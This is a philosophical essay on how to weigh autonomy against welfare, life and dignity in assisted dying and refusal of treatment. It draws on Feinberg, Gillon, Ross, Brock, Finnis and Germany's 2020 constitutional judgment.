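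The brief leaves more room for welfare than Feinberg does. It suggests that a state might refuse help to people who are not terminally ill, on the ground that most of them would later be grateful, and it leaves open whether this would be justified. That prediction doesn't depend on any religious or philosophical view about the meaning of life. The brief objects to overriding a choice on the basis of such a view, but a state with good evidence about what people will later think of their own lives may have a different kind of reason.

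In June 1997 the Court ruled unanimously against the patients. Dworkin, writing in The New York Review of Books, argued that the unanimity was deceptive, because five of the six justices who wrote opinions had not rejected such a right in principle. The legal argument has weakened since then, because it relied heavily on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 abortion decision that the Court overruled in 2022. The moral argument does not depend on that precedent.

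### Gillon's "first among equals"

Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The British doctor and ethicist Raanan Gillon accepted all four, but argued in his 2003 paper *Ethics needs principles* that respect for autonomy should be "first among equals". He gave two main reasons. The first is that morality of any kind is possible only for beings who can think and decide for themselves.

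Gillon's other reason is that the remaining principles depend on autonomy. To benefit a patient, a doctor has to find out what the patient counts as a benefit. One patient may see a transfusion as lifesaving, while another may believe it brings eternal damnation. Gillon added that he knew he ought to eat less cheese and bacon fat but had decided not to, and he doubted that forcing him would make the world better. He argued that justice also depends on autonomy, because meeting people's needs takes other people's resources, and it would be unjust to take these without a democratic process in which the owners have a say.

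*Principlism, medical individualism, and health promotion in resource-poor countries* attributes to Gillon the view that the other principles "presuppose (and can be reduced to)" respect for autonomy. Gillon claimed only that autonomy is an integral component of the others, and a component can be indispensable without being the most important value. A surgeon needs an accurate diagnosis to operate well, but the diagnosis doesn't matter more than the patient's recovery. The argument that autonomy comes first because it makes morality possible would give life a better claim than autonomy, since a person has to be alive to decide anything.

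The claim about beneficence also applies only to patients who have views of their own, since a doctor can relieve a newborn's pain without respecting any choice.

Gillon gave autonomy greater weight than the other principles, but not lexical priority. When a colleague asked him about a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving transfusion although his young children depend on his earnings, Gillon said the refusal should prevail. His main reason was that a system of compulsory treatment would do far more harm than good, so his defense of the refusal depends partly on a prediction about everyone's welfare. He also accepted that enough harm to others can justify overriding a person's autonomy, and that people elsewhere may reasonably give autonomy less weight. He said he had been told in Beijing that Chinese ethicists accept the principle but weigh it less heavily against the good of the group.

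### The German judgment of 2020

In Germany, neither suicide nor helping with it was a crime. In 2015, after several organizations and individuals had openly offered such help, parliament made it an offence to provide it as a "business-like" service, punishable by up to three years in prison. According to *The right to a self-determined death* (Horn, 2020), the term covered any help that someone might repeat, paid or unpaid, and many doctors feared that the law would also apply to ordinary pain control and the withdrawal of treatment.

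Seriously ill people, doctors, lawyers and associations that offered help challenged the law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020*. The judges derived a right to a self-determined death from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. The right includes the freedom to end one's own life, to seek help and to accept it if offered. It does not entitle anyone to help, because no one can be obliged to assist.

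The court did not restrict the right to people who are ill, because officials would then have to judge whether a person's motives were good enough. The judges thought this incompatible with the constitution's idea of freedom, and held that a person who decides responsibly owes no one an explanation. They also held that dignity is the reason for self-determination and doesn't limit it, rejecting some opponents' argument that people who end their lives destroy the basis of their own dignity.

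The judges also took the dangers seriously. Experts told them that 80 to 90 percent of people who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt later regard it as a mistake, and that depression, which even doctors often miss, is common among people who end their lives. The court therefore held that a decision is free only if it is informed, lasting, and unaffected by an acute mental disorder or undue pressure. It also accepted that if such services came to seem normal, old and ill people might feel they had to justify staying alive. Nobody had proved that this would happen, but the judges found it plausible enough for parliament to act on.

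The Bundesverfassungsgericht applied a proportionality test to decide whether parliament had gone too far. A law that restricts a basic right must have a legitimate purpose, be capable of serving it, be no harsher than necessary, and impose a burden in reasonable proportion to the benefit. The judges agreed that protecting free decisions, and life through them, was a legitimate purpose, and that a criminal ban could serve it. Parliament could not, however, aim simply to keep the number of assisted suicides low or to express the majority's disapproval. The judges left open whether a milder law would have worked as well, because the ban's burden was out of proportion to its benefit in any case.

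The judges said that protecting other people can justify many restrictions, but the ban failed because it left people with a right they could hardly use. Parliament had pointed out that occasional private help remained legal, but few doctors were willing to give it, and professional rules forbade it in much of the country. Better palliative care could not make up for this, since no one has to accept it, and the state could not just expect people to go abroad for help. One patient told the court that an association's promise of help, made before the ban, had enabled him to accept his illness and go on living.

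The Bundesverfassungsgericht's proportionality review was partly ordinary weighing. But the court held that the state's duty to protect life and self-determination can override a person's freedom only where something endangers that person's ability to decide freely. The value of the person's life gives the state a reason to check a decision, discourage a hasty one and improve care, but no further reason to prevent a decision once it is free and settled. This comes close to giving autonomy lexical priority over the person's own life, while still allowing weighing when other people's interests are involved.

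The judges left parliament considerable freedom to regulate. Parliament may require counselling and waiting periods, license the services and ban dangerous forms of help. It may not require a diagnosis of terminal or incurable illness, but it may ask for different evidence of a lasting wish to die in different circumstances. A healthy young person could therefore face a longer wait than someone who is dying, as long as the wait is meant to test whether the wish will last.

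German law has changed only piecemeal since then. In 2021 the national doctors' assembly removed the ban on helping with suicide from its model professional code. In July 2023 the Bundestag rejected two competing bills. One would have restored a criminal ban, with exceptions for people who had passed a psychiatric assessment and received counselling, while the other relied mainly on counselling. Ordinary criminal law still applied, and in 2024 courts in Essen and Berlin each sentenced a doctor to three years in prison for assisting the suicide of a mentally ill person whose decision, the judges found, had not been free. Killing someone at their request, including voluntary euthanasia by a doctor, remained a crime under a separate provision.

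### Small gains in autonomy and large losses

Suppose a competent man asks for help to die today. His doctors tell him that a test result due tomorrow will very probably show that they can cure him, and that he could then expect thirty good years. He understands this, has thought about his decision for months, and doesn't want to wait. Everyone who has examined him agrees that his choice is fully voluntary. A law that made him wait a day would reduce his control over his life very little and might give him decades he would be glad of. Yet if autonomy has strict priority over his welfare, the law wrongs him.

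Arneson argues that violations of the same right can differ greatly in seriousness. A right against theft covers a spare shirt button as well as a house, and a right against interference covers seat-belt laws as well as a religious government that dictates how everyone must live. Since the good at stake can be enormous, he thinks a slight violation must sometimes be justified, and he calls the refusal ever to allow one "fanaticism". Malm (2005) confirms that Feinberg's view allows no such exceptions, however great the harm or mild the coercion.

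Feinberg could defend a day's delay as a fair way to make sure the choice is voluntary, and the German court would allow it on similar grounds. But in this example the checks are complete, so a further day could serve only the man's own good.

Feinberg also considered drawing the boundaries of sovereignty more narrowly, so that they protect only the critical decisions of a life. A liberal would then not have to fight over the most trivial cases, such as seat belts. But this doesn't clearly help with the man in the hospital, because whether to die is as critical as a decision can be, while whether to die today or tomorrow may not be. Someone has to decide which of these the law interferes with, and will probably do so by asking how much the delay matters to him. Anyone who reasons this way is still weighing the man's control against other things when drawing the boundaries of his sovereignty.

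A better reply is that a right is of little use if others can override it whenever they think enough is at stake. A great deal is always at stake in decisions about dying, so such a right would fail the people who need it most. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion at thirty may lose fifty years of life. If doctors could treat her by force for that reason, her right to refuse would protect her only when the refusal hardly mattered.

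This is a good reason to make the right very strong, but it doesn't quite show that the right must be absolute. Forcing blood into a woman who believes it will damn her is a grave violation, while making a man wait until tomorrow is a slight one. Someone who weighs both the good at stake and the seriousness of the interference can protect the woman and still let the law delay the man. But they can't offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Feinberg's defenders may value that guarantee enough to accept the result in the rare case of the man, particularly if they distrust the officials who would judge.

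Feinberg's own position also contains some tension. Arneson notes that Feinberg allowed governments to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking for smokers' own good. If harm to oneself is a good reason for a tax, it is hard to see why it should be no reason at all for a prohibition. Feinberg answered that criminal punishment is so much more coercive that it differs in kind. That may explain why harm to oneself should hardly ever be enough to justify a prohibition, but it doesn't explain why it should carry no weight.

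### Which choices concern only oneself

Feinberg held that sovereignty covers only self-regarding decisions, meaning those that directly and primarily affect the interests of the person who makes them. He never claimed that a person's choice defeats other people's claims. Sovereignty gives a patient no right, for example, to a donor organ ahead of others on the waiting list.

Feinberg knew that almost every decision affects someone else. He described a bachelor who works hard all day, drinks himself into a stupor every evening and wakes up fresh. The man's colleagues may be sad for him, and he contributes less to the economy than he might, but Feinberg thought these effects too remote to make his drinking anyone else's business. He thought a policeman being drunk on duty was other people's business. Feinberg admitted that some cases would fall in between, and compared them to twilight, which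 doesn't stop people from telling day from night.

A person with few ties who asks for help to die resembles the bachelor. On Feinberg's view, a willing helper doesn't change this. The German judges partly disagreed. They held that a decision to die with other people's help is not purely private, because organized services can affect the choices of people who never asked for them. This was part of their reason for letting the state regulate such help.

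The Witness with young children is harder to classify. His death would deprive them of their father and their income, and it is difficult to call these losses indirect. If his refusal is therefore not self-regarding, his sovereignty doesn't protect it, and people would lose control over their own bodies by having children. Hardly any defender of autonomy would accept that. But if his refusal counts as self-regarding despite these losses, the reason must be that control over one's own body is important enough to prevail even when others lose a great deal.

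That may well be true, but it is a judgment about how much two things matter, which Feinberg's ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. Feinberg could say that the children have a claim to their father's support but not to his body, so the father wrongs nobody by refusing blood. This argument fits the refusal well but fits a request for assisted dying less well, because a healthy father who asks for help to die isn't resisting an intrusion on his body, and his children could reasonably say that the support he owes them includes staying alive while they need him.

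## The case for weighing several values

The father who refuses a blood transfusion has a claim to control his own body, and his children have a claim to his support. Neither claim looks like a version of the other. Pluralists think that many moral conflicts are like this, and most pluralists who write about medicine add that no single value always takes priority. They need this second point against Feinberg, who agreed that a person's good counts for something but still put the right to decide first. The point that there are several basic values counts only against monists, who recognize just one.

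### Whether one value could explain everything

*Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* (Blum, 2023) lists things people value, including the pleasure of a meal, knowledge of the universe, a good play, a loving relationship and a selfless act. It is hard to believe that these are all good for the same reason and differ only in how good they are. A dying woman may likewise care about being free of pain, keeping a clear mind, hearing the truth about her illness and making peace with her son.

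Hedonists answer that such things differ only in how they produce pleasure. Suppose two dying women each receive a letter of forgiveness signed by an estranged son. The first letter is real, but relatives forged the second. Both women die equally happy. If only pleasure matters, the second woman lost nothing, but most people would say she missed something important. Blum uses a similar argument from Robert Nozick, about two lives that feel alike although only one contains real knowledge. A hedonist can say people's reaction to the forged letter is a mistake, perhaps because lies usually end in pain and people have learned to dislike even harmless ones. But that doesn't explain why the woman herself, if asked beforehand, would probably have preferred a real letter to a forgery she would never detect.

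A more promising kind of monism holds that what is good for people is getting what they want. This seems to unite autonomy and welfare, because a doctor who gives a patient what she wants both respects her choice and benefits her. But people sometimes want things by mistake, or want things that are bad for them. The philosopher James Griffin therefore counted only informed desires, but he saw that this shifts attention from the desire to the merits of what is desired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on value pluralism suggests that whatever determines which desires count looks like a further value. That doesn't seem to follow if the limit only excludes desires based on factual errors. If a man wants to die because he has misread a scan, one can set his wish aside without appealing to a second value. But a theory that also sets aside a well-informed man's wish to die over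 a passing disappointment must rely on some idea of what is good for him apart from what he wants.

Mill tried to keep pleasure as the only value while ranking some pleasures above others. This ranking would explain why a patient might prefer one clear-headed afternoon with her family to any number of comfortable, drowsy days. A monist who counts only amounts could say that comfort adds less and less as the days go by, but Griffin thought such a preference can make sense even if the lesser good never loses its value. Blum considers Mill's version of monism stronger than one that counts only amounts, provided its defenders can explain why pleasures of different quality are not simply different values.

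Monists also point out that their theory is simpler. It can explain why friendship and knowledge are good, while pluralism seems only to list them as goods. The philosopher Patricia Marino answers that using fewer principles doesn't make an explanation better. If there are several values, the true explanation has to mention them. Simplicity might decide between two theories that handled particular cases equally well, but the simplest theories, such as hedonism, handle some cases badly.

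Values also seem to call for different responses. Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, observes that parents don't love their children as an "aggregate child collective", in which they could trade one child for another. Similarly, a doctor tries to increase a patient's comfort, but she respects the patient's refusal by obeying it, not by trying to maximise the number of refusals that are respected. A monist could say that obeying refusals is the best way to produce welfare in the long run, and Gillon's defence of the Witness relied partly on such a prediction. But the patient's right would then last only as long as the prediction held, which most people who believe in the right would not accept.

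### Regret after the right choice

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker argued that a person can choose rightly and still have good reason to regret what was lost. Blum gives the example of a mayor who builds a road through a forest because it will improve many people's lives. She may be right both to build the road and to regret the loss of the forest. Similarly, a man with advanced cancer might accept drugs that relieve his pain but leave him too drowsy to talk. His wife agrees that he chose well, but regrets that they can no longer talk. If only one thing mattered and his choice gave him more of it, it's unclear what there would be to regret. Stocker argues that the better option doesn't make up for losing the lesser one because it is good in a different way.

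Thomas Hurka replied that monists can make sense of regret too. Someone who can give either five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another should give the ten, but she can still regret that the first person gets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this isn't a moral loss by the hedonist's own standard, which counts how much pleasure there is, not who gets it. Blum adds that regretting being unable to help both people is different from regretting one's choice between them. Another monist, Ole Moen, suggests that regret comes from emotional attachment to the option given up. Blum doubts this, because even an observer with no attachment to the forest can see that the mayor had something to regret.

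Hurka's reply works better when the two options contain different goods. The wife could believe that only her husband's welfare matters, that comfort and conversation are both parts of it, and that he had to give up one of them. Her regret is therefore compatible with welfare being the only basic value, as long as welfare has several parts.

Monists have more trouble than pluralists explaining a doctor's regret when he honours a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood and she dies at thirty. The doctor may believe that he acted rightly and that she lost fifty good years. If only welfare matters, he must either find a greater gain in welfare or conclude that he made a mistake. A pluralist can say that he was right and that her death was a terrible loss. But someone who gives autonomy strict priority over other values can say this too, so regret doesn't show whether people should rank values or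 weigh them.

### Duties that other duties can outweigh

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave pluralism the form that medical ethics later adopted. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* (Ebbesen and Pedersen, 2007) lists the seven duties Ross recognized in his book *The Right and the Good* (1930): fidelity (which includes keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and non-maleficence. Ross called them prima facie duties, a name that can misleadingly suggest they only appear to be duties. Each one gives a person what philosophers now often call a pro tanto reason, which has real weight but can be outweighed by other reasons.

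A person's actual duty is what she ought to do once she has taken all these reasons into account. Suppose a doctor has promised to sit with a dying patient at five o'clock, and at five another patient starts to bleed badly. The promise gives her a duty to go, and the second patient's danger gives her a duty to stay. Either duty alone would settle what she should do. Since both apply, she has to judge which is stronger, and her actual duty is to stay and stop the bleeding. The promise still has some force, so she ought to send a colleague to the first patient and explain herself later. If the second patient had only wanted another blanket, she should have kept her promise, even though the same two duties conflicted.

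Ross therefore did not need to say that helping people always comes before keeping promises, or the reverse. A lexical ranking would put the same duty first in both of the doctor's cases, and so would give the wrong answer in one of them.

Respect for autonomy is not among Ross's seven duties, and it isn't obvious which of them would explain why a doctor may not force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness. Beneficence seems to favour doing so. Perhaps the force itself counts as a harm, or perhaps the list needs an eighth duty. The example gives some support to the monists' complaint that a list needs explaining, because pluralists who disagree about what belongs on it have no deeper principle to consult. They can test their lists against cases like this one, but people who see the cases differently may end up with different lists.

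### Conflicts with no right answer

Isaiah Berlin, a political philosopher, thought that reason cannot settle conflicts between basic values. According to Blum, Berlin's earlier work held that such values have no common standard, so it makes no sense to ask which is greater or whether they are equal. On this view, people can only choose by their own preferences, which ends the conflict without solving it. Berlin considered this tragic but unavoidable, and he associated the search for a final solution with totalitarian thinking. He also thought the need to make such choices explained why people value the freedom to choose so highly.

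Berlin's claim gives a pluralist good reason to take patients' choices seriously. If nobody can show whether two clear weeks are worth more than six drowsy ones, a doctor who imposes an answer has no better grounds for it than the patient, who has to live with it. But this argument covers only goods within the patient's own life, so it gives her no authority to settle a conflict between her wishes and another person's needs. And if autonomy is one of the basic values, Berlin's claim applies to it too and can't be used to show that autonomy outranks welfare or life.

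Berlin's view is hard to accept as a claim about every conflict. Blum points out that parliaments constantly weigh liberty against equality, and that their debates would be pointless if reasons could never favour one answer. Many conflicts at the bedside also have clear answers. Hardly anyone thinks that respecting a patient's wish a minute sooner could matter as much as decades of life. When a conflict seems impossible to settle, people may not know enough. Berlin later gave up part of this position in an essay he wrote with Williams. A more moderate claim is that no single ranking of values is right for every case, although many cases have a right answer. That claim fits Ross's view and is all that most pluralists in medicine need, though they still have to explain how anyone finds the answer.

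### The four principles

Beauchamp and Childress treat their four principles much as Ross treated his duties. Each principle binds a doctor unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. Ebbesen and Pedersen set out what each involves:

- Respect for autonomy forbids controlling people's choices, and also requires doctors to inform patients, check that they understand and help them decide.
- Beneficence requires doctors to prevent and remove harm, to do good, and to weigh the possible benefits of an action against its possible harms.
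- Non-maleficence forbids inflicting physical or mental harm.
- Justice concerns the fair distribution of care, including a right to a decent minimum of it.

Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their four principles (respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice), because how much each one matters depends on the circumstances. For example, a dying man's wish to stop taking a drug that gives him a little more time should be respected, but if he has infectious tuberculosis and wants to spend his last weeks on an open ward among friends, the danger to the other patients outweighs his wish.

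Doctors need more than the principles to reach an answer. Beauchamp and Childress call for them to consult clear cases of right conduct, the relevant facts and practical experience, and they give rights, virtues and emotional responses as much importance as principles. They believe people in all cultures who care about morality accept these principles, although people disagree about how to interpret and balance them.

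Ebbesen and Pedersen interviewed twelve Danish doctors and molecular biologists and found all four principles in how they described their work. The four doctors, who treated cancer patients, thought that respecting autonomy obliged them to discuss the prognosis in light of the patient's own wishes and ideas, as well as to accept the patient's decision. Twelve interviews in one country cannot show that every culture shares the principles, and agreement would not prove them correct. But the doctors' remarks illustrate why respecting autonomy and caring for a patient's welfare often involve the same conversation.

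### The joint view

The main pluralist position on assisted dying is the joint view, which requires both autonomy and a benefit to the patient. Politicians also combine these two values. *Pinpointing the politics of passing away*, a 2026 study of parliamentary speeches, found that members who wanted few barriers to assisted suicide often appealed to autonomy as part of an argument about helping people who suffer.

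The philosopher Frances Kamm explains how death could benefit the person who dies, which puzzles some people because nobody is left to enjoy the benefit. She compares a longer life with a shorter one. If the rest of a person's life would contain only misery, the shorter life would contain less misery and so be better. Death would then benefit the person by preventing the worse life, just as an early death usually harms someone by preventing a better one.

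The American philosopher Dan Brock gave the classic defence of the joint view in *Voluntary Active Euthanasia* (1992). He argued that the two values behind a patient's right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, self-determination and well-being, also support euthanasia at a patient's request. Self-determination lets people live by their own idea of a good life and take responsibility for it. Well-being normally counts against death, but a patient who refuses further treatment has usually decided that her life has become a burden, and a patient who asks for euthanasia makes the same judgment. Brock did not think that this obliges any particular doctor to help, because doctors' own values deserve respect as well.

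Jurriaan de Haan describes the relation between the two values more precisely, in a passage that Davis and Mathison quote. He calls the request a contributing factor and the patient's condition an "enabling/disabling factor". Similarly, a promise gives a person a reason to do what she promised, but only if nobody forced her to make it. The absence of force allows the promise to count, but it isn't a second reason to keep it. On de Haan's account, a request to die likewise counts only if the patient's suffering is unbearable and hopeless. An exceptionally firm request therefore cannot make up for a lack of such suffering, as it could if the doctor simply added the two together.

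Sumner requires that suffering be intolerable and have a medical cause, and that there be no other treatment the patient will accept. Intolerable suffering could make death a benefit, and the lack of an acceptable treatment means that no less drastic option would work. The medical cause has little to do with welfare, since grief can hurt as much as illness. Sumner included it because he regards assisted dying as a medical treatment. A pluralist could drop this requirement, which would avoid the problem of defining a medical condition, and still insist that a patient's life has become bad enough for death to be a benefit.

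Sumner's position contains a tension. *Assisted Death*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, explains that he thinks autonomy should take priority when a competent patient's decision conflicts with her well-being. Yet he also requires that death be no worse for the patient than living on. If a healthy woman autonomously asks to die, the priority of autonomy seems to favour granting her request, but the welfare condition rules it out. Sumner could reply that the priority of autonomy lets patients refuse treatment that would do them good, but does not by itself justify someone else in ending their lives. He would then need to explain why autonomy carries so much more weight when a patient refuses treatment than when she asks to die.

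It may also seem odd for people who believe in weighing values to defend two fixed requirements. If one value can make up for a shortfall in another, a very old man's long-settled wish to die might make up for his suffering being bad but not quite intolerable. A pluralist could accept this about particular cases and still want the law to apply both requirements, because doctors who weighed each case freely would sometimes make fatal mistakes. De Haan answers differently, arguing that whether there is anything to weigh depends on the suffering.

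### Being wrong about one's own good

Davis and Mathison consider the suffering requirement redundant, because anyone who autonomously asks to die has already judged that her life is no longer worth living. A pluralist can reply that her life may be worth living even if she judges otherwise, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on voluntary euthanasia connects with Philippa Foot. If so, an autonomous request can rest on a false judgment, and a welfare condition would sometimes exclude such a request.

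Such mistakes needn't come from a lack of information. Whether death would benefit someone depends on what the rest of her life would have been like, and people can predict this badly. Brock noted that many people adjust to serious disabilities and find meaning in new activities. *Beneficence‐Based Obligations and Ethics Consultation in Assisted Dying* (Marckmann and Hirsch, 2025) notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can barely move or speak, differ in how they judge their quality of life. Suppose a man asks to die three weeks after an accident has paralysed him. He knows that many people in his position come to value their lives, but he is sure that he will not. He may be competent, informed and free of pressure. But if he would have come to love his life again, death would be a great loss to him, whatever he believes now.

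This answers the charge of redundancy well, but it doesn't show that a willing doctor must refuse him, because Davis and Mathison can say that people are entitled to make their own mistakes. The disagreement would then shift from whether a patient's choice guarantees his welfare to whether his welfare should limit his choice.

Some defenders of the joint view can give this answer more easily than others. Sumner lets the patient determine what she can tolerate, so she can hardly be wrong about whether she meets that part of his condition. Brock wrote that for many severely ill or dying patients there is no objective standard, "only the competent patient's judgment". If a patient's judgment is what makes death a benefit to her, Davis and Mathison are right about such patients. But Brock also said that a choice made in clinical depression need not be evidence that life is no longer a benefit,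 which suggests that a competent choice is evidence of something beyond the choice itself. A defender of the joint view could say that a patient's judgment is nearly conclusive evidence when she is severely ill and close to death, and weaker evidence when she may have decades to live.

Marckmann and Hirsch accept the four principles but reject welfare as a condition of access. They do think that well-being has an objective side, and they borrow Brock's idea of "primary functions", such as reasoning, communicating and moving around, which almost any plan of life requires. Doctors can see how badly an illness has damaged these functions, and so how strong the reasons are to continue treatment. But only the patient, they argue, can say when she has reached the "tipping point" at which death becomes preferable, because a pluralistic society has no agreed standard for this. For them, beneficence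 means offering better care, telling a patient frankly if living on seems better for her, and helping individual doctors decide whether to take part.

A doctor who can't locate the tipping point may still know that someone is far from it. Most people would be confident of this about a healthy teenager who has failed an exam. Marckmann and Hirsch could answer that the law should not impose even a confident judgment about someone else's life when citizens disagree about what makes life good. This is a reason for lawmakers to be cautious, but it doesn't show that the judgment is false or that a doctor may ignore it in deciding what is right.

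If people can be wrong when they ask to die, they can also be wrong when they want to live. The joint view also requires a request, so it never permits ending the life of someone who wants to go on living, however bad that life looks to others. *The Dialectic of Autonomy and Beneficence in the Standard Argument* disputes that anyone can consistently combine the two values to get this result.

### A patient who wants to stop ventilation

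Brock describes a woman with ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. She depends completely on a ventilator and always will. She is clearly competent, finds her condition intolerable and keeps asking her doctors to take her off it. Most people think they should.

Respect for autonomy gives the doctors a duty to stop a treatment the patient refuses. It also gives them a duty to make sure she knows what else they could offer, understands what will happen if the treatment stops, and can talk the decision over without pressure.

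Beneficence gives clinicians reason to find out what another year would be like for a patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment. They might be able to improve her sleep, help her communicate or arrange for her to live at home. If she still found her life intolerable, treatment would offer little benefit to weigh against her refusal. The clinicians would also owe her comfort and company as she died.

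Non-maleficence does not clearly favour continuing, because although she will die if the ventilator is stopped, going on with a treatment that she finds unbearable also harms her. Brock accepted that a doctor who stops the ventilator kills her. He argued that a greedy son who secretly did the same thing to protect his inheritance could not credibly say that he had merely allowed his mother to die. But Brock also argued that killing is normally wrong because it takes away a future that the victim values, and that people can waive their right not to be killed, as this woman has. Many doctors prefer to say that the disease causes her death once treatment stops, but continuing harms her on either description.

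Considerations of justice include how society has treated her and the interests of other people. If she wants to stop only because nobody will pay for nurses at home, she has a complaint that stopping the ventilator doesn't resolve. Marckmann and Hirsch would have the team consider the interests of her family and the staff and offer the family support, but those interests would rarely be a good reason to keep treating her.

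The principles largely agree in her case. They conflict much more if the patient is a man with pneumonia who will probably need the ventilator for only another week and then recover completely. If he asks his doctors to stop now, beneficence is a strong reason to continue. The doctors should find out what he fears, try to relieve it and urge him to wait. If he still refuses, most people who weigh the principles would say that the doctors must stop, because forcing treatment on a competent man is a grave wrong even when it would save him. Feinberg would reach the same conclusion without weighing the principles against each other.

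If this man asked for assisted dying instead, a defender of the joint view would refuse, because his life is about to be good again. The woman with ALS could qualify. Davis and Mathison argue that requests deserve the same treatment as refusals. A pluralist can reply that the weight of autonomy depends on what others would do to the patient. Treating the man by force would invade his body, while declining to help him die would leave him free to refuse the ventilator.

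## The case for a different single value: welfare, life or dignity

The man with pneumonia would gain decades of good life if his doctors kept him on the ventilator against his will for one more week. Anyone who thinks welfare is the only basic value has to explain why the doctors should stop. Other philosophers and lawyers think the protection of life, or the worth of a person, settles whether anyone may help a patient to die. They have to explain why the patient's suffering and wishes make no difference.

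### Welfare as the only value

Utilitarians think people ought to do whatever produces the most welfare in total, counting everyone equally. Hedonists among them value autonomy as a means to welfare, partly because the fear of losing control makes many dying people miserable. Preference utilitarians, who equate welfare with people getting what they want, give choices a more direct role, because people's wishes about their own deaths are often among their strongest.

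The Australian philosopher Peter Singer used preference utilitarianism to defend voluntary euthanasia in *Practical Ethics* (1979). On his account, killing a person is normally wrong largely because it frustrates her wish to go on living, and a patient who wants to die has no such wish. He also argued that euthanasia on request, unlike killing people against their will, gives nobody a reason to be afraid. Singer later became a hedonistic utilitarian and continued to support voluntary euthanasia.

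Even preference utilitarians do not treat autonomy as a separate value. The patient's wish counts because it is strong, and other people's strong wishes count too. If a patient only mildly wants to live and her large family badly wants her to die, a preference utilitarian weighs their wishes on the same scale as hers.

John Stuart Mill gave self-direction a larger place. In *On Liberty* (1859), he declined to rely on any idea of right independent of utility, yet he defended almost complete freedom in matters that concern only oneself. He considered individuality an element of well-being because people who choose their own way of life develop abilities that others leave unused. Feinberg adopted Mill's idea of sovereignty but treated it as basic, while Mill thought its justification depended on making people's lives go better.

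But if self-direction is an ingredient of welfare, a person can have more or less of it. If the doctors treated the man with pneumonia by force, he would lose a week of running his own life and gain perhaps thirty years of it. Mill's theory then seems to give them even more reason to do so.

The usual reply relies on a distinction the British philosopher R. M. Hare drew between two levels of moral thinking. On his view, people should follow firm principles in ordinary life without calculating. In calmer moments, they should choose those principles by asking which would have the best results if people really held them. Doctors are often short of time and information, and may trust their own forecasts too much. If they felt free to override refusals whenever they expected a benefit, they would often be wrong, and frightened patients would stay away from hospitals. A good doctor should therefore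 find it almost unthinkable to treat a competent patient by force, even when force seems likely to do good.

Hare's reply explains why a utilitarian hospital could have much the same rules as any other, but it is less satisfying about the man himself. If the forecast is right, Hare's view implies that forcing treatment would have been best, and that the doctor held back only out of a generally useful habit. Most people would say that force would wrong this man, however accurate the forecast. Like Gillon's defence of the Witness, the reply rests on a prediction, which would fail if doctors became very good at telling which patients would later be grateful. A utilitarian can avoid this by saying that making one's own decisions is so large a part of welfare that no number of extra years could compensate for a single violation. But it's hard to believe anyone would reach that conclusion by looking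 only at how well people's lives go.

Neil Gorsuch, now a justice of the US Supreme Court, raised a different objection in *The Right to Assisted Suicide* (2000). In the 1950s two lawyers, Glanville Williams and Yale Kamisar, weighed the costs and benefits of legal euthanasia, with Williams concluding in favour and Kamisar against. Gorsuch thought neither could have succeeded, because no neutral scale can compare a rational adult's interest in choosing death with an elderly widow's interest in not dying at the hands of a greedy nephew. Utilitarians can answer that both interests concern welfare and that a quantity can be meaningful even if it is hard to measure. Gorsuch's objection is at least as awkward for pluralists who weigh values, since they don't claim to have a single scale.

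### The rule against intentional killing

If life had lexical priority over every other value, doctors would have to prolong it whatever the consequences. They would have to keep the woman with ALS on her ventilator and spend whatever it took to give a dying man another hour. Almost nobody accepts this view, which Keown (2024), a legal scholar, dismisses in *Physician-Assisted Suicide* as "sheer vitalism". The principle he defends, which he calls the sanctity or inviolability of life, forbids intentionally killing innocent people or helping them to kill themselves. It doesn't require anyone to prolong life as much as possible, so a doctor who stops a burdensome treatment doesn't break it, even if the patient dies sooner.

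English and American law long applied this rule regardless of the victim's condition or wishes. Gorsuch cites a 1920 case in which Michigan's supreme court upheld the murder conviction of a husband who had helped his terminally ill wife to die at her request. Keown cites an English case in which a mother killed her severely brain-damaged son, and the Lord Chief Justice said that a disabled life was "not one jot less precious" than any other.

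Keown argues that a law allowing some patients help to die would have to treat their lives as less worth living than other people's, and that it would soon be hard to deny euthanasia to patients who cannot ask for it. But the equal value of lives doesn't by itself explain why killing is wrong when the person asks for it. A law that granted every competent request would also treat people equally. Marquis observes in a review of Keown's book *The Law and Ethics of Medicine* that Keown leaves the philosophical defence of the principle to others.

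The most developed defence comes from John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, who is a pluralist. His basic goods are life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. A basic good is something people can sensibly pursue without further purpose, as a man overboard struggles to stay afloat. Finnis belongs to the new natural law school. According to NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, its members hold that the basic goods are incommensurable and that none, including life, ranks above the others.

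Finnis reaches an absolute rule by adding that people must respect every basic good in every act. *Finnis and Aquinas on the Good of Life* (2002), which criticizes his conclusions, sets out the reasoning: life is a basic good, acting directly against a basic good is always wrong, and so deliberately taking human life is always wrong. People who destroy one good to get another usually say they gain more than they lose, but Finnis denies that this comparison makes sense when the goods share no measure.

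People may still choose among goods. A musician who could have been a surgeon saves fewer lives, but she doesn't attack life. Gorsuch, who adopts Finnis's theory, adds that nobody can avoid every bad side effect. Eisenhower, for example, knew that thousands of his own soldiers would die in the invasion of Europe. But people can always refrain from doing harm on purpose, so they can always keep a rule against intentional killing.

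Incommensurability supports the rule less well than it seems to. If nothing can show whether relief from agony or the last week of a life is worth more, one might conclude that a patient may reasonably choose either. Finnis gets a prohibition only by insisting that nobody may ever choose to destroy a basic good, which supporters of assisted dying deny. Shea (2022) explains that natural law theorists themselves disagree about whether anyone can compare the basic goods.

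One may also doubt that life is good in itself, apart from what it makes possible. Gorsuch points to families who care for years for someone in a coma, but they may do so because they love the person or hope for a recovery. Even if they value life in itself, their example shows only that preserving it can be reasonable, not that nobody may give it up.

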